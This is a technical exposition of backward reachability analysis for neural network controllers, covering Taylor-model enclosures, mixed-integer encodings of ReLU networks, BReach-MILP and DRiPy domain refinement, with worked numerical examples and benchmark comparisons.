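Once the plant is linear with a bounded disturbance, an analyst can invert it. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry et al., 2025) does this along a planned trajectory, starting from the goal. At each step, the method uses a Minkowski difference to shrink the next set to the points that would stay inside it under any linearisation error and physical disturbance within the bounds. It then solves Ax + Bu + c for x, allowing any input in a chosen range, and keeps only the part of the result inside the box where the error bound holds. *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2022) also linearises step by step, and its main contribution is a fast way to compute an inner approximation of the Minkowski difference.

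In the running example, we linearise the plant around the nominal state 1.8 and the network's input there, −0.9, using a box of half-width 0.2. This gives 1.8x + u − 1.62 with an error of at most 0.02, so the target [0.5, 1] shrinks to [0.52, 0.98]. If u may be anything in [−1.5, −0.3], then 1.8x must lie in [2.44, 4.10] and x in [1.356, 2.278]. Intersecting this interval with the box leaves [1.6, 2].

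This is an inner set of the backreachable set, so from each state in it some input leads to the target, but the given controller may not apply that input. From 1.6, an input of −0.5 leads to 0.78, inside the target, but the example's controller applies −0.8 and the state lands on 0.48, just outside. Xu and colleagues' theorem likewise guarantees only that a suitable input exists. This is what they need because they are designing a controller, not analysing a given one. They train a network to steer each state towards the centre of the next set.

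They say that the trained network has no formal guarantee because reachability tools can't handle enough dimensions or time steps, so they test it in simulation. For a simple car model, they ran 1,000 simulations from each of three starting points, and every run avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns such samples into a confidence level, gives a further run at least a 99.9% probability of success. This bound applies when starts and disturbances are drawn at random in the same way as in the tests, so a rare bad state could still exist. When they enlarged one starting set by 10, 20 and 30%, every run still succeeded, which is possible because an inner set need not contain every state that succeeds.

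The inversion requires A to be invertible at each nominal point. In the running example A equals x̃, so the method fails at x̃ = 0. For plants of the form x + δg(x, u), Xu and colleagues show that a short enough time step δ guarantees invertibility. Xue, She and Easwaran point out in *Under-Approximating Backward Reachable Sets by Semialgebraic Sets* that conservative linearisation is also often very pessimistic, because it produces convex sets while the backward sets of nonlinear systems are generally far from convex.

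### Enclosing a differential equation

The methods so far take the plant as a formula for the next state. If that formula came from a differential equation by a simple time-stepping rule, the proof covers the rule's output and not the equation's true solution. Taylor models can enclose the solution itself, at every moment of the step, through an operation called Picard iteration. It rests on the fact that a solution of ẋ = g(x) satisfies

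x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ g(x(s)) ds

The tool guesses a polynomial and a remainder, puts them into the right-hand side, and checks whether the result stays within the guess. If it does, the guess contains the true solution. Otherwise the tool enlarges the remainder and tries again.

For ẋ = −x with x₀ in [0.9, 1.1] and a step of 0.1, we can guess the polynomial x₀(1 − t) with remainder [−0.001, 0.006]. Integrating this guess gives x₀(1 − t + t²/2) plus a remainder between −0.0006 and 0.0001. Moving the term x₀t²/2, which is between 0 and 0.0055, into the remainder gives a new remainder within [−0.0006, 0.0056]. This is inside the guessed remainder, so the enclosure is valid. Linking many such steps gives a flowpipe, a chain of sets that covers all trajectories over a time interval. The tool Flow\*, which Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan describe in a paper of the same name, builds flowpipes this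 way and chooses step sizes and polynomial degrees adaptively.

Without a controller, such a system can be run backward by replacing t with −t in its Taylor expansion. For ẋ = −x, the second-degree forward map is x(1 − t + t²/2) and the backward map is y(1 + t + t²/2). After 0.1 time units, the state 1 moves to 0.905, and the backward map returns it to 1.00003. Chen and colleagues show that the backward remainder needs no second Picard iteration, because an interval that encloses the forward Lagrange remainders also encloses the backward ones after multiplication by (−1)ᵏ⁺¹, where k is the degree in t. Starting a new flowpipe from the end of the forward one would be slower and give a looser enclosure, since it would include the forward overestimate.

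The method uses the backward map to improve forward sets. A state is reachable at time t exactly when the backward flow carries it into the initial set, so bounds on the backward flow give both an outer and an inner reachable set. The inner set also requires a proof that it is connected and contains at least one reachable state. The tests covered nine systems with two to seven variables and measured the inner set's width as a fraction of the outer set's, in the worst direction. For a jet engine with two variables, this fraction was about 0.8 after four time units and took 56 seconds to compute. For a biological model with seven variables, it was about 0.25 and took 632 seconds. For the chaotic Rössler system, it was about 0.5 at time 1.5, but the method found no inner set at time 1.6.

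Xue and colleagues compute actual backward sets. They cover the target's boundary with small boxes, carry the boxes backward in time with interval Taylor methods, and fit a region with a polynomial boundary inside the result. In their example, an oscillating electrical generator, the backward set is curved. They describe it with a single polynomial, while an earlier method filled it with 129 boxes. None of these systems contains a neural controller.

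### Why a held input blocks time reversal

A digital controller reads the state at the start of each interval, computes an input, and holds it until the next reading. Let Φ(y, u) be the state from which a constant input u leads to y over one interval. Reversing the plant gives Φ easily enough. But the input was u = π(x), computed from the earlier state x, which is the unknown. The equation to solve is therefore

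x = Φ(y, π(x))

with x on both sides.

This equation may have several solutions or none, even for a very simple plant. Suppose ẋ = u, with u = −2·ReLU(x) held for one second. From x = 1, the input is −2 and the state moves to −1. From x = −1, the input is zero and the state stays at −1. The state −1 therefore has two predecessors, and no positive state has any. This happens because the input is held constant; if the controller updated it continuously, each state would have exactly one past.

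Faster sampling makes it easier to compute a state's predecessor. In this example, the predecessor x of a state y satisfies x = y − δπ(x), where δ is the length of the sampling interval and the output of π changes at most twice as fast as x. When δ is below half a second, the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two candidate values of x closer together. The equation then has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution finds. This argument fails when δ is one second. Even at shorter intervals, repeated substitution gives the predecessor of only one state, while an analyst needs an enclosure of the predecessors of a whole set.

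### Reversing under every input

One workaround is to reverse the plant under every allowed input, then discard the state-input pairs that the controller would not produce. Suppose the target in the one-second example is [−1.1, −0.9] and the allowed inputs are [−3, 0]. Reversing the plant gives x = y − u, which ranges over [−1.1, 2.1]. Requiring u = π(x) leaves [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1], whose combined length is an eighth of the original interval's.

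Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carry this out for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's 45 networks choose among five commands: a strong or weak turn to either side, or no turn. The position equations contain sines and cosines of the heading, but at a fixed turn rate the velocity only rotates, so adding the velocity components as states makes the plant linear, with eight dimensions. Its exact inverse over one second is a matrix exponential.

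The search starts from every possible collision, defined as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and reverses the plant under each command. It then runs the network on the resulting states and keeps those where the network issues that command. Because the network can't be run on infinitely many states, the method rounds each state to a grid before it enters the network. The search continues backward until no predecessors remain or it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which counts as a possible starting state.

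The result is exact for the rounded system, but the original system may behave differently. When the proof failed, Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found starting states from which the original system also collides. Simulating the original system confirms these collisions without any proof about rounding, so the negative conclusion in their title holds under their assumptions of perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system.

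This case is unusually convenient because there are five commands and the plant is linear under each. With a continuous range of inputs and a nonlinear plant, the analyst would treat the input as an extra state that stays constant during the interval and compute a backward Taylor model in both the state and the input. Enforcing u = π(x) would still require encoding the network.

### Putting a forward model in a constraint problem

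*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead keeps the dynamics in forward time and solves for the earlier state. The controller's dependence on that state then becomes another constraint, and a linear Taylor model can provide the constraints for the plant.

In the running example, take the box [1.4, 2.2]. Linearising about 1.8 gives 0.5x² ∈ 1.8x − 1.62 + [0, 0.08]. The neuron is active throughout the box, so u = −0.5x and

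next state ∈ 1.3x − 1.62 + [0, 0.08]

Some value in this range lies in [0.5, 1] when x is in [1.569, 2.015], which is the outer set. Every value does when x is in [1.631, 1.954], which is the inner set. Both sets come from one model and are close to the exact piece, [1.618, 2]. The inner set needs no proof of connectedness here because the forward model holds for every state in the box.

On the whole domain [−2, 3], the same approach gives a remainder of [0, 3.125]. Every state can then reach the target in the relaxed loop, so the outer set is the entire domain.

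Higher-degree Taylor models would be tighter on moderately sized boxes, but they would require either a nonlinear solver with guaranteed bounds or a second relaxation of the polynomial into linear pieces. With a MILP solver, the practical choice is to use a linear Taylor model on each of many small cells, which together form a piecewise-linear bound.

### Taylor-based tools for neural controllers

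The Taylor-model tools for neural controllers work forward in time. Akinwande and colleagues describe methods like those in Flow\* and CORA, which follow trajectories from an initial set, as not naturally suited to backward analysis. No published method appears to run a Taylor-model flowpipe backward through a loop with a given neural controller.

The network needs separate treatment even in forward tools, because Taylor's theorem requires derivatives and ReLU has no derivative at zero. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials, which don't need derivatives, and bounds the approximation error. POLAR and CROWN-Reach combine Flow\* with methods that bound the network's output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) criticizes both tools for reducing a Taylor model to plain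 intervals before it enters the network, which discards the links between variables. Its own tool, DiffReach, computes upper and lower linear bounds on the network with the same slope. Such a pair is a linear Taylor model, so DiffReach can pass Taylor models directly between the plant and the network.

DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by sampling. It is less reliable over long horizons. In a continuous-time quadrotor test, 42% of runs ended with sets of infinite volume, and splitting the initial sets cut this to 24%.

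*Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) also computes inner sets forward. One of its worked examples is x² − x on [2, 3], which is twice the running example's closed-loop map for positive x. The slope on this interval is between 3 and 5, and the value at the midpoint is 3.75. Moving from the midpoint to either endpoint therefore changes the function by between 1.5 and 2.5, so the range contains [2.25, 5.25] and lies within [1.25, 6.25]. The true range is [2, 6]. Halving the inner bounds shows that, in the running example, every next state in [1.125, 2.625] has a predecessor in [2, 3]. An inner set can prove that a system is unsafe, since some starting state must reach any obstacle that overlaps the set. It doesn't identify that starting state, as a backward set would.

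Forward tools can still do part of a backward analysis. DiffReach's linear models already include the network and have the form that the constraint problem needs, so an analyst could divide the operating domain into cells, run DiffReach for one step from each, and solve two linear programs per coordinate in every cell whose forward set intersects the target. Shen and Chou do not try this. With ten cells per axis, it would take a thousand runs for a plant with three state variables and a million for one with six.

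## Computing a one-step outer set with mixed-integer programming

Once the plant has piecewise-linear bounds, a MILP solver can search directly for the most extreme states that lead into the target. Rober and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 method, BReach-MILP. Newer methods keep much of its structure but outperform it on larger systems.

### The order of the computation

The analyst supplies the plant, the network, the target set, the operating domain, the control limits and an error tolerance for OVERT. The computation then has five steps:

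1. Bound the plant over the whole operating domain.
2. Find a box around the backreachable set. This program leaves the network out and lets the control input take any value within its limits. It requires the next state to lie in the target, then minimises and maximises each state coordinate.
3. Bound the plant again, this time over the box from step 2.
4. Encode the network over the same box, using binary variables.
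5. Minimise and maximise each coordinate again, with the network now setting the control input. The resulting box is the outer set.

Step 2 discards no state from which the controller drives the system into the target set in one step, provided the controller's output stays within its limits. If a network's output might exceed them, the analyst can clip it. Zhang and colleagues point out that two extra ReLU layers are enough to do this.

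Steps 2 and 5 each solve two programs per state coordinate. BReach-MILP uses concrete computation to go further back in time, so it repeats steps 2 to 5 for each time step. For a robot with two state coordinates, nine time steps require 36 programs with the network and 36 without it. The number of programs grows linearly with the number of coordinates, but the time to solve a single program can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

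The analyst can stop early in two cases. If the programs in step 2 have no solution, no state in the domain can enter the target under any allowed input, so there are no earlier sets to compute. If the outer set lies inside the target, the sets for all earlier steps do too. Rober and colleagues used the second rule on a linear quadrotor model and stopped after one step.

If the solver reaches its time limit before it finds the true minimum, the analyst must use the proven lower bound, which is never above that minimum. The best solution found so far may be too high, and using it could cut dangerous states out of the set. Sidrane and colleagues use the proven bound even when the solver finishes, to guard against rounding errors. Anyone implementing BReach-MILP from the paper should note that its formulas use the upper-bound symbol for the minimum and the lower-bound symbol for the maximum.

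### Encoding a ReLU

Rober and colleagues take their network encoding from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, who developed it to test whether small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Let z be the input to a neuron, h = max(z, 0) its output, and z₋ and z₊ known lower and upper bounds on z, with z₋ < 0 < z₊. A binary variable a records whether the neuron is active. The constraints are:

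- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z₊a
- h ≤ z − z₋(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

In the running example, the neuron's input is the state x, which lies in [−2, 3]. The last two constraints become h ≤ 3a and h ≤ x + 2(1 − a), and the control input is u = −0.5h.

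A MILP solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which relaxes the problem to a linear program. It then branches, fixing the variables one after another and solving a new linear program each time. When a is free to vary, the example's constraints allow any h up to 0.6x + 1.2. This gives u ≥ −0.3x − 0.6, the same affine lower bound used earlier for the linear plant. Branching then removes the error that this relaxation introduces.

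These constraints are the tightest possible for a neuron whose input can take any value between z₋ and z₊. In a network, z is a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs, and constraints that use the bounds on those outputs can be tighter. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) derive such constraints in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* and report substantially shorter solve times on image classifiers. The tighter constraints don't change the answer, because the simpler ones are exact once every binary variable is fixed.

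### Encoding a maximum

The plant's bounds need a similar encoding. OVERT writes each piecewise-linear bound as a weighted sum of "hat" functions, one per breakpoint. Each hat equals 1 at its own breakpoint and 0 at the others, and OVERT builds it from maxima and minima of linear functions. Because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), one encoding covers both.

Let w = max(y₁, …, yₘ), where each yᵢ lies between lᵢ and rᵢ. Give each yᵢ a binary variable aᵢ, which equals 1 if yᵢ supplies the maximum. Write Rᵢ for the largest upper bound among the other terms. Tjeng and colleagues' constraints are:

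- w ≥ yᵢ for every i
- w ≤ yᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Rᵢ − lᵢ) for every i
- a₁ + … + aₘ = 1

For the chosen term, the first two constraints give w = yᵢ. For every other term, the second constraint has no effect, because its right-hand side is at least Rᵢ, which the maximum cannot exceed. A term whose upper bound is below another term's lower bound can never be the maximum, so the analyst can drop it.

In the running example, suppose we split the domain at 0 and draw one chord on each side. The upper bound on 0.5x² is then −x on the left and 1.5x on the right, which is the same as w = max(−x, 1.5x). Over [−2, 3], −x ranges from −3 to 2 and 1.5x ranges from −3 to 4.5. Besides w ≥ −x and w ≥ 1.5x, the program therefore contains

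w ≤ −x + 7.5(1 − a₁) and w ≤ 1.5x + 5(1 − a₂), with a₁ + a₂ = 1

The lower bound on 0.5x² needs no binary variables, since the program can impose both midpoint tangents at once.

### Where the neuron bounds come from

The MILP requires a lower bound z₋ and an upper bound z₊ on each neuron's input. Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get them. For a neuron with input 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 3], the smallest possible input is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and the largest is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds for every neuron in the network.

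Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer when the region is a box, but it becomes loose in deeper layers because it treats neurons as independent. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], and two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each output can reach 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 2, but the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. A linear program that relates both outputs to x finds the correct bound because its relaxed constraints limit the outputs to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

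The difference matters if the next neuron receives |x| − 1.5. Interval arithmetic puts its input between −1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron needs a binary variable. The linear program lowers the upper limit to −0.5, which proves that the neuron is always inactive, so its output is zero and it needs no binary variable. A neuron whose input is never negative likewise needs only a linear equation.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. On a classifier of handwritten digits, this order cut the average time per image from 7.8 seconds to 3.5. Computing the neuron bounds over only the small region of permitted changes saved much more time. With bounds that covered every possible image, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the solver explored about 650 linear programs per image instead of two.

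Step 4 of BReach-MILP also restricts the input region, encoding the network over the backreachable box instead of the whole domain, but the gain is likely to be smaller. Tjeng and colleagues could verify a network with 107,496 ReLUs because only about 1,900 of them could change sign within the small region around a typical image. A backreachable box can cover much of the state space, so a far larger share of a controller's neurons may need binary variables.

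OVERT's verifier uses a third method, which computes each neuron's bounds from a limit on how fast the network's values can change. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) compares the time spent computing tighter bounds with the time those bounds save.

Neuron bounds that are too narrow make the result wrong, while loose bounds only slow the solver down. If the analyst set the upper bound in the running example to 1.8 instead of 3, the constraints h ≤ 1.8a and h ≥ x would rule out every x above 1.8. The outer set would then omit the states between 1.8 and 2, which do enter the target, and the solver would give no warning.

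### Solving the running example

We can now compute an outer set for the example, starting with the plant bounds over the whole domain and leaving the control limits aside. With one piece over [−2, 3], the bounds are

0.5x − 0.125 ≤ 0.5x² ≤ 0.5x + 3

For x ≤ 0 the controller outputs zero, and the next state can be anything between these two lines. Some value in that range lies in the target [0.5, 1] if the lower line is at most 1 and the upper line is at least 0.5:

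- 0.5x − 0.125 ≤ 1, so x ≤ 2.25
- 0.5x + 3 ≥ 0.5, so x ≥ −5

Every x in [−2, 0] satisfies both. For x ≥ 0, the controller outputs −0.5x, which cancels the slope, so the next state can be anywhere from −0.125 to 3, whatever x is. This range contains the whole target. With one piece, the outer set is therefore the entire domain.

Splitting the plant's bounds at 0 gives much better results:

| | x in [−2, 0] | x in [0, 3] |
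|---|---|---|
| Bounds on 0.5x² | −x − 0.5 to −x | 1.5x − 1.125 to 1.5x |
| Control input | 0 | −0.5x |
| Possible next states | −x − 0.5 to −x | x − 1.125 to x |
| Lowest next state is at most 1 | −x − 0.5 ≤ 1, so x ≥ −1.5 | x − 1.125 ≤ 1, so x ≤ 2.125 |
| Highest next state is at least 0.5 | −x ≥ 0.5, so x ≤ −0.5 | x ≥ 0.5 |
| States that remain | [−1.5, −0.5] | [0.5, 2.125] |

The remaining states are [−1.5, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 2.125]. They contain the exact set, [−1.414, −1] ∪ [1.618, 2], and have a total length of 2.625, compared with 0.796 for the exact set. The controller's encoding is exact, so all of the excess comes from the bounds on the plant dynamics.

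BReach-MILP would return a larger set, the interval from −1.5 to 2.125, which it finds by minimising and maximising x. This interval includes the states between −0.5 and 0.5, although the program's constraints rule them out. The analyst can exclude these states by minimising and maximising x separately on each side of 0, which takes four programs instead of two. The single interval is only 6% longer than the hull of the exact set.

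The position of the split also matters. Two pieces of equal width meet at 0.5 and leave [−1.708, 0] ∪ [1, 2.025]. Compared with the result of splitting at 0, this set is tighter on the right and looser on the left, and its box is slightly longer. Splitting at 0 also has the advantage that the neuron doesn't change state within either piece.

### What the control limits add

Steps 2 and 3 are meant to improve on bounds built over the whole domain. Take control limits of [−1.5, 0], the exact range of the network's output. With the plant split at 0, the possible next states under any allowed input are:

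- for x ≤ 0, from −x − 2 to −x, which leaves [−2, −0.5]
- for x ≥ 0, from 1.5x − 2.625 to 1.5x, which leaves [0.333, 2.417]

The backreachable box is therefore [−2, 2.417], about 12% shorter than the domain. Bounding the plant again over this box changes only the right-hand piece, which now ends at 2.417:

1.208x − 0.730 ≤ 0.5x² ≤ 1.208x

The slack on that piece falls from 1.125 to 0.730. With the controller's −0.5x added, the next state lies between 0.708x − 0.730 and 0.708x. The condition on the upper end now requires x ≥ 0.706, up from 0.5, which tightens the left-hand limit of the outer set. The condition on the lower end requires x ≤ 2.442, which is beyond the box, so the right-hand limit moves out from 2.125 to the edge of the box at 2.417.

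The new bounds have less slack overall but are worse near x = 2. The midpoint tangent touches the parabola at 1.5 on the old piece and at 1.21 on the new one, and the lower bound gets looser farther from that point. The old tangent is still valid, so the analyst can keep both and get [0.706, 2.125]. Placing tangents at the ends of each piece, as OVERT does, also avoids the problem and gives a right-hand limit of 2.2 with the bounds over the domain and 2.03 after the rebuild.

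The benefit of step 2 depends on how tight the control limits are. If they were [−3, 3] in the example, the relaxed plant could reach the target from every state in the domain, and steps 2 and 3 would achieve nothing. Akinwande and colleagues criticise the method because tight limits on a controller's output are often hard to obtain. Their alternative repeats the calculation with the outer set as the new domain.

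### The ground-robot experiment

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a robot that moves in a plane and has to avoid a square obstacle at the origin. The state is the robot's position, and the network chooses a speed v and a heading θ once per second:

next pₓ = pₓ + v·cos θ

next p_y = p_y + v·sin θ

The network has three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. The team trained it on about a million examples from a hand-designed rule that steers the robot around the obstacle. Forward analysis failed on the linear version of this task, where the starting region was centred five units left of the obstacle.

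The proof depends on the network's behavior. The training rule never commands a speed above about 1.41 units per second, and the starting region is 3.5 units from the obstacle's nearest edge. A robot free to choose any heading at that speed could hit the obstacle in three steps, so an analysis based on control limits alone could prove safety for at most two steps.

Step 3 also helps less with this plant than with most. The plant's only nonlinear terms, v·cos θ and v·sin θ, depend on the control input and not on the position, so shrinking the box of positions does not tighten the plant's bounds unless the analyst also narrows the ranges of v and θ. A smaller box can still tighten the neuron bounds.

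BReach-MILP used concrete computation to find outer sets for nine time steps, and none of them touched the starting region. This proved that the robot avoids the obstacle at each of those steps.

The sets also unexpectedly extended further and further to the right, whereas in the linear version they stayed close to the obstacle. This meant that the robot might drive left into the obstacle from positions where it should have been moving away from it. Loose bounds could also have caused this, so the team sampled states from the first outer set and simulated them for one step, and some did hit the obstacle.

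They traced the fault to how the network represents headings, as numbers from 0 to 2π. Both ends of this range mean "right". The training rule sets a heading near 0 just above the x-axis and near 2π just below it. These headings are almost the same direction but are far apart as numbers. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so somewhere between those positions its output must take every value in between, including π, which means "left". A robot to the right of the obstacle with that heading drives straight at it.

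The proof still holds because the starting region is on the other side, where a heading of π takes the robot away from the obstacle. Representing headings from −π to π would not remove the fault, because the network's output would then pass through 0 instead of π and the robot would drive into the obstacle from the left. Rober and colleagues note that the backward sets would then extend left into the starting region and the system would be unsafe.

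A simple verdict of "safe" would have hidden all of this. The dangerous strip along the x-axis may also be so thin that random simulations could easily miss it, but the MILP cannot miss it because it searches the whole domain.

### Larger systems

The ground robot has two state variables and a network of 30 neurons. Akinwande and colleagues tested the 2022 approach on harder problems in 2026, using its hybrid variant, HyBReach-MILP. They compared it with their own method, DRiPy, which replaces OVERT's rewriting with polyhedral enclosures and does not need control limits. Both methods encoded five steps in one problem, with a limit of 900 seconds per solver call. These are the results for the smallest controllers, before DRiPy's repeated refinement of the domain:

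| Benchmark | State variables | HyBReach-MILP, seconds | DRiPy, seconds | HyBReach-MILP, volume | DRiPy, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 5,501 | 61 | 1,840 | 151 |
| Attitude | 6 | 1,872 | 78 | 373,000 | 25,700 |

On TORA, the older method was faster and its set was 14% smaller, which is consistent with OVERT's rewriting being more precise in forward analysis. On the other two plants, whose dynamics contain products of state variables, the older method often ran out of time.

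The timeouts also explain much of the difference in volume, since the solver's proven bounds may still have been far from the optimum. On the attitude benchmark, the resulting box covers 63% of the operating domain, which is too much to be useful in practice, while DRiPy's box covers about 4%.

With refinement, DRiPy's sets were more than 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's on the unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller on the attitude benchmark, and DRiPy took less time. BReach-MILP is still reasonable for plants with few state variables and simple nonlinear terms if the analyst knows the control limits. For larger plants, starting with polyhedral enclosures and refining the domain is better.

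## Shrinking the domain on which the plant is bounded

Tight bounds on the plant require a small domain around the earlier states that lead to the target, but finding such a domain is the purpose of the backward analysis. Any outer set, however loose, contains all of these states, so the analyst can start with a rough one, rebuild the bounds over it and solve again for as long as the set keeps shrinking.

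### From DRIP to DRiPy

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) introduced this loop for linear plants, where only the network needs relaxing. DRIP first uses the control limits to compute a box around the backreachable set. If the target requires a·x′ ≤ b for the next state x′, DRIP finds a linear lower bound m·x + n ≤ a·x′ that accounts for the network and holds over the current set. Every state in that set that enters the target must then satisfy m·x + n ≤ b, so DRIP removes the states that don't and repeats the calculation over the rest.

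On a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line, DRIP's final set had 371 times less error than an earlier box-based method's, with a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds. Part of the gain came from the shape of the sets. Boxes stopped improving after five passes, while DRIP's flat-faced polytopes could follow the true sets more closely. On a linear ground robot, 15 passes shrank the one-step outer set until it lay inside the obstacle, which proves that the robot can never hit the obstacle from any state outside it. However, the number of polytope faces can grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

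DRiPy, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, extends the loop to nonlinear plants and goes back to boxes. It begins with D equal to the operating domain and repeats five steps:

1. Encode the network over D as a MILP.
2. Build polyhedral enclosures of the plant over D.
3. Minimise and maximise each coordinate of the earlier state, requiring that state to lie in D and the next state to lie in the target.
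4. Save D as D_old, and replace D with the box from step 3.
5. Stop if vol(D_old)/vol(D) − 1 is below a threshold α, or after a set number of passes.

Their experiments used α = 0.01 and a limit of ten passes. With six state variables, a 1% change in volume means the average side length changes by less than 0.2%, so this threshold is fairly strict.

Step 3 is a standard operation in global optimisation called optimality-based bound tightening. *Impact of domain reduction techniques in polynomial optimization* (2024) describes the same pattern of two subproblems per variable, one for each bound.

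DRiPy needs no control limits because its first domain is the operating domain itself. DRIP still uses control limits to compute its first box, although Akinwande and colleagues credit it with removing this requirement. An analyst who knows good limits can still use them to get a smaller starting box for DRiPy.

### Why no dangerous state is lost

Let P be the set of states in the operating domain that the controller drives into the target in one step. We want to show that D contains P after every pass.

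D contains P at the start, by definition. Suppose D contains P before some pass, and take any state x in P. Since x lies in D, the plant's bounds and the neuron bounds built over D are valid at x. The true control input and the true next state therefore satisfy all the constraints, and the next state lies in the target. So x is a feasible solution of every program in step 3. Each coordinate of x then lies between the minimum and maximum for that coordinate, so x is in the new box. By induction, D contains P after any number of passes.

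The analyst can stop after any pass and still have a valid outer set, because the proof doesn't require the loop to converge. The solver's bounds must be proven, however. An invalid bound is worse here than in a single computation, because every later pass confines x to the current box and cannot recover a state that an earlier pass cut off. The guarantee still covers only the original operating domain.

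### Refining the running example

In the running example, splitting the plant's bounds at 0 left the intervals [−1.5, −0.5] and [0.5, 2.125]. We can treat these as separate domains and refine each with a single plant piece, that is, one chord and one midpoint tangent.

On [−1.5, −0.5] the new bounds are

−x − 0.5 ≤ 0.5x² ≤ −x − 0.375

The controller outputs zero here, so the next state lies between these two lines. The upper line must be at least 0.5, which gives x ≤ −0.875. The lower line must be at most 1, which gives x ≥ −1.5 as before. Repeating the calculation on both sides gives:

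| Pass | Left part | Right part | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.5, −0.5] | [0.5, 2.125] | 2.625 |
| 2 | [−1.5, −0.875] | [1.269, 2.125] | 1.481 |
| 3 | [−1.436, −0.974] | [1.544, 2.038] | 0.956 |
| 4 | [−1.432, −0.995] | [1.606, 2.017] | 0.848 |
| Limit | [−1.431, −1] | [1.618, 2.013] | 0.825 |
| Exact set | [−1.414, −1] | [1.618, 2] | 0.796 |

Two refinements cut the total length by almost two thirds. With α = 0.01, both parts stop after the sixth pass, very close to the limit.

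The loop doesn't converge to the exact set. The inner ends, −1 and 1.618, become exact because the chord touches the parabola at the ends of each interval. The outer ends depend on the midpoint tangent, which lies below the parabola there, so some excess remains no matter how many passes we make. OVERT's tangents at the ends of the interval would remove this excess. On the left, each pass would then be a step of Newton's method for solving 0.5x² = 1, and the outer end would move from −1.5 to −1.4167 and then to −1.4142. A loop that has stopped improving may need different bounds rather than more passes.

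Now suppose we keep only the box that BReach-MILP would report, [−1.5, 2.125], and refine that with one plant piece. The bounds are

0.3125x − 0.049 ≤ 0.5x² ≤ 0.3125x + 1.594

The slack is 1.643, more than three times the width of the target. For every x in the box, some next state between these bounds lies in the target, even after we add the controller's output. The pass therefore removes nothing, and DRiPy stops.

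Using two plant pieces that meet at 0 doesn't shrink the reported box either. The constraints then rule out every state between −0.667 and 0.889, but the smallest and largest feasible x are still −1.5 and 2.125. Tangents at the ends would trim the box to [−1.417, 2.005], but it could never be smaller than the hull [−1.414, 2], most of which is a gap in the set.

### When to split

Refining a box can only move its sides inward, so to remove excess from the middle, the analyst has to split the box and keep the parts separate.

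The cut point doesn't have to be chosen carefully. Cutting [−1.5, 2.125] at its midpoint, 0.3125, and bounding the plant over each half leaves [−1.5, −0.447] and [1.158, 2.125]. This removes 44% of a box that refinement alone could not shrink, and both parts can now be refined further.

Refining first makes sense because a pass over one box takes less computation than a pass over many. Splitting makes sense once a pass removes little and the plant's slack is still large compared with the target. If the slack is already small, the remaining excess probably comes from the shape of the set, and splitting helps only if the analyst reports the parts as a union. Taking the hull of all the parts at the end would bring this excess back.

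The computation grows quickly if every axis is split. One cut along each of six axes gives 64 cells, and with twelve programs per cell, a single pass takes 768 programs. It is therefore better to cut the variables that appear in the plant's nonlinear terms, which in the unicycle are speed and heading. Cutting the position range does not tighten the plant's bounds, though it can separate parts of the set that lie far apart.

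Rober and colleagues use simulation to choose which regions to split. They sample states, draw a rectangle around those that enter the target, and split only the regions outside that rectangle, starting with the farthest. On a linearised quadrotor, this reduced the runtime from 1,365 seconds to 28. The rule suits a method that reports a single box, since no split inside the rectangle could shrink that box. In the running example, it would never split regions inside the gap, because the rectangle covers them.

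Other recent methods also split the domain as they iterate. Albool and Shoukry's method, which handles networks with polynomial activations, alternates between bounding a region and contracting it, then splits whatever remains undecided. At each split, it estimates which cut would most reduce the gap between the bounds. It can also cut a neuron's range instead of an input's, which tends to work better in high dimensions, where any single input contributes little to a neuron's range.

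CLIPPER, a forward method that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, splits the states at intermediate time steps as well as the initial states. With 96 subproblems in each case, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial states alone. CLIPPER bounds the later states separately for each cell, because the bounds for a cell are valid only for trajectories that pass through it.

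### Several steps need several domains

The soundness proof above covers one time step. To cover more steps, the computation runs the whole loop, takes the final box as the new target, and starts again from the full operating domain.

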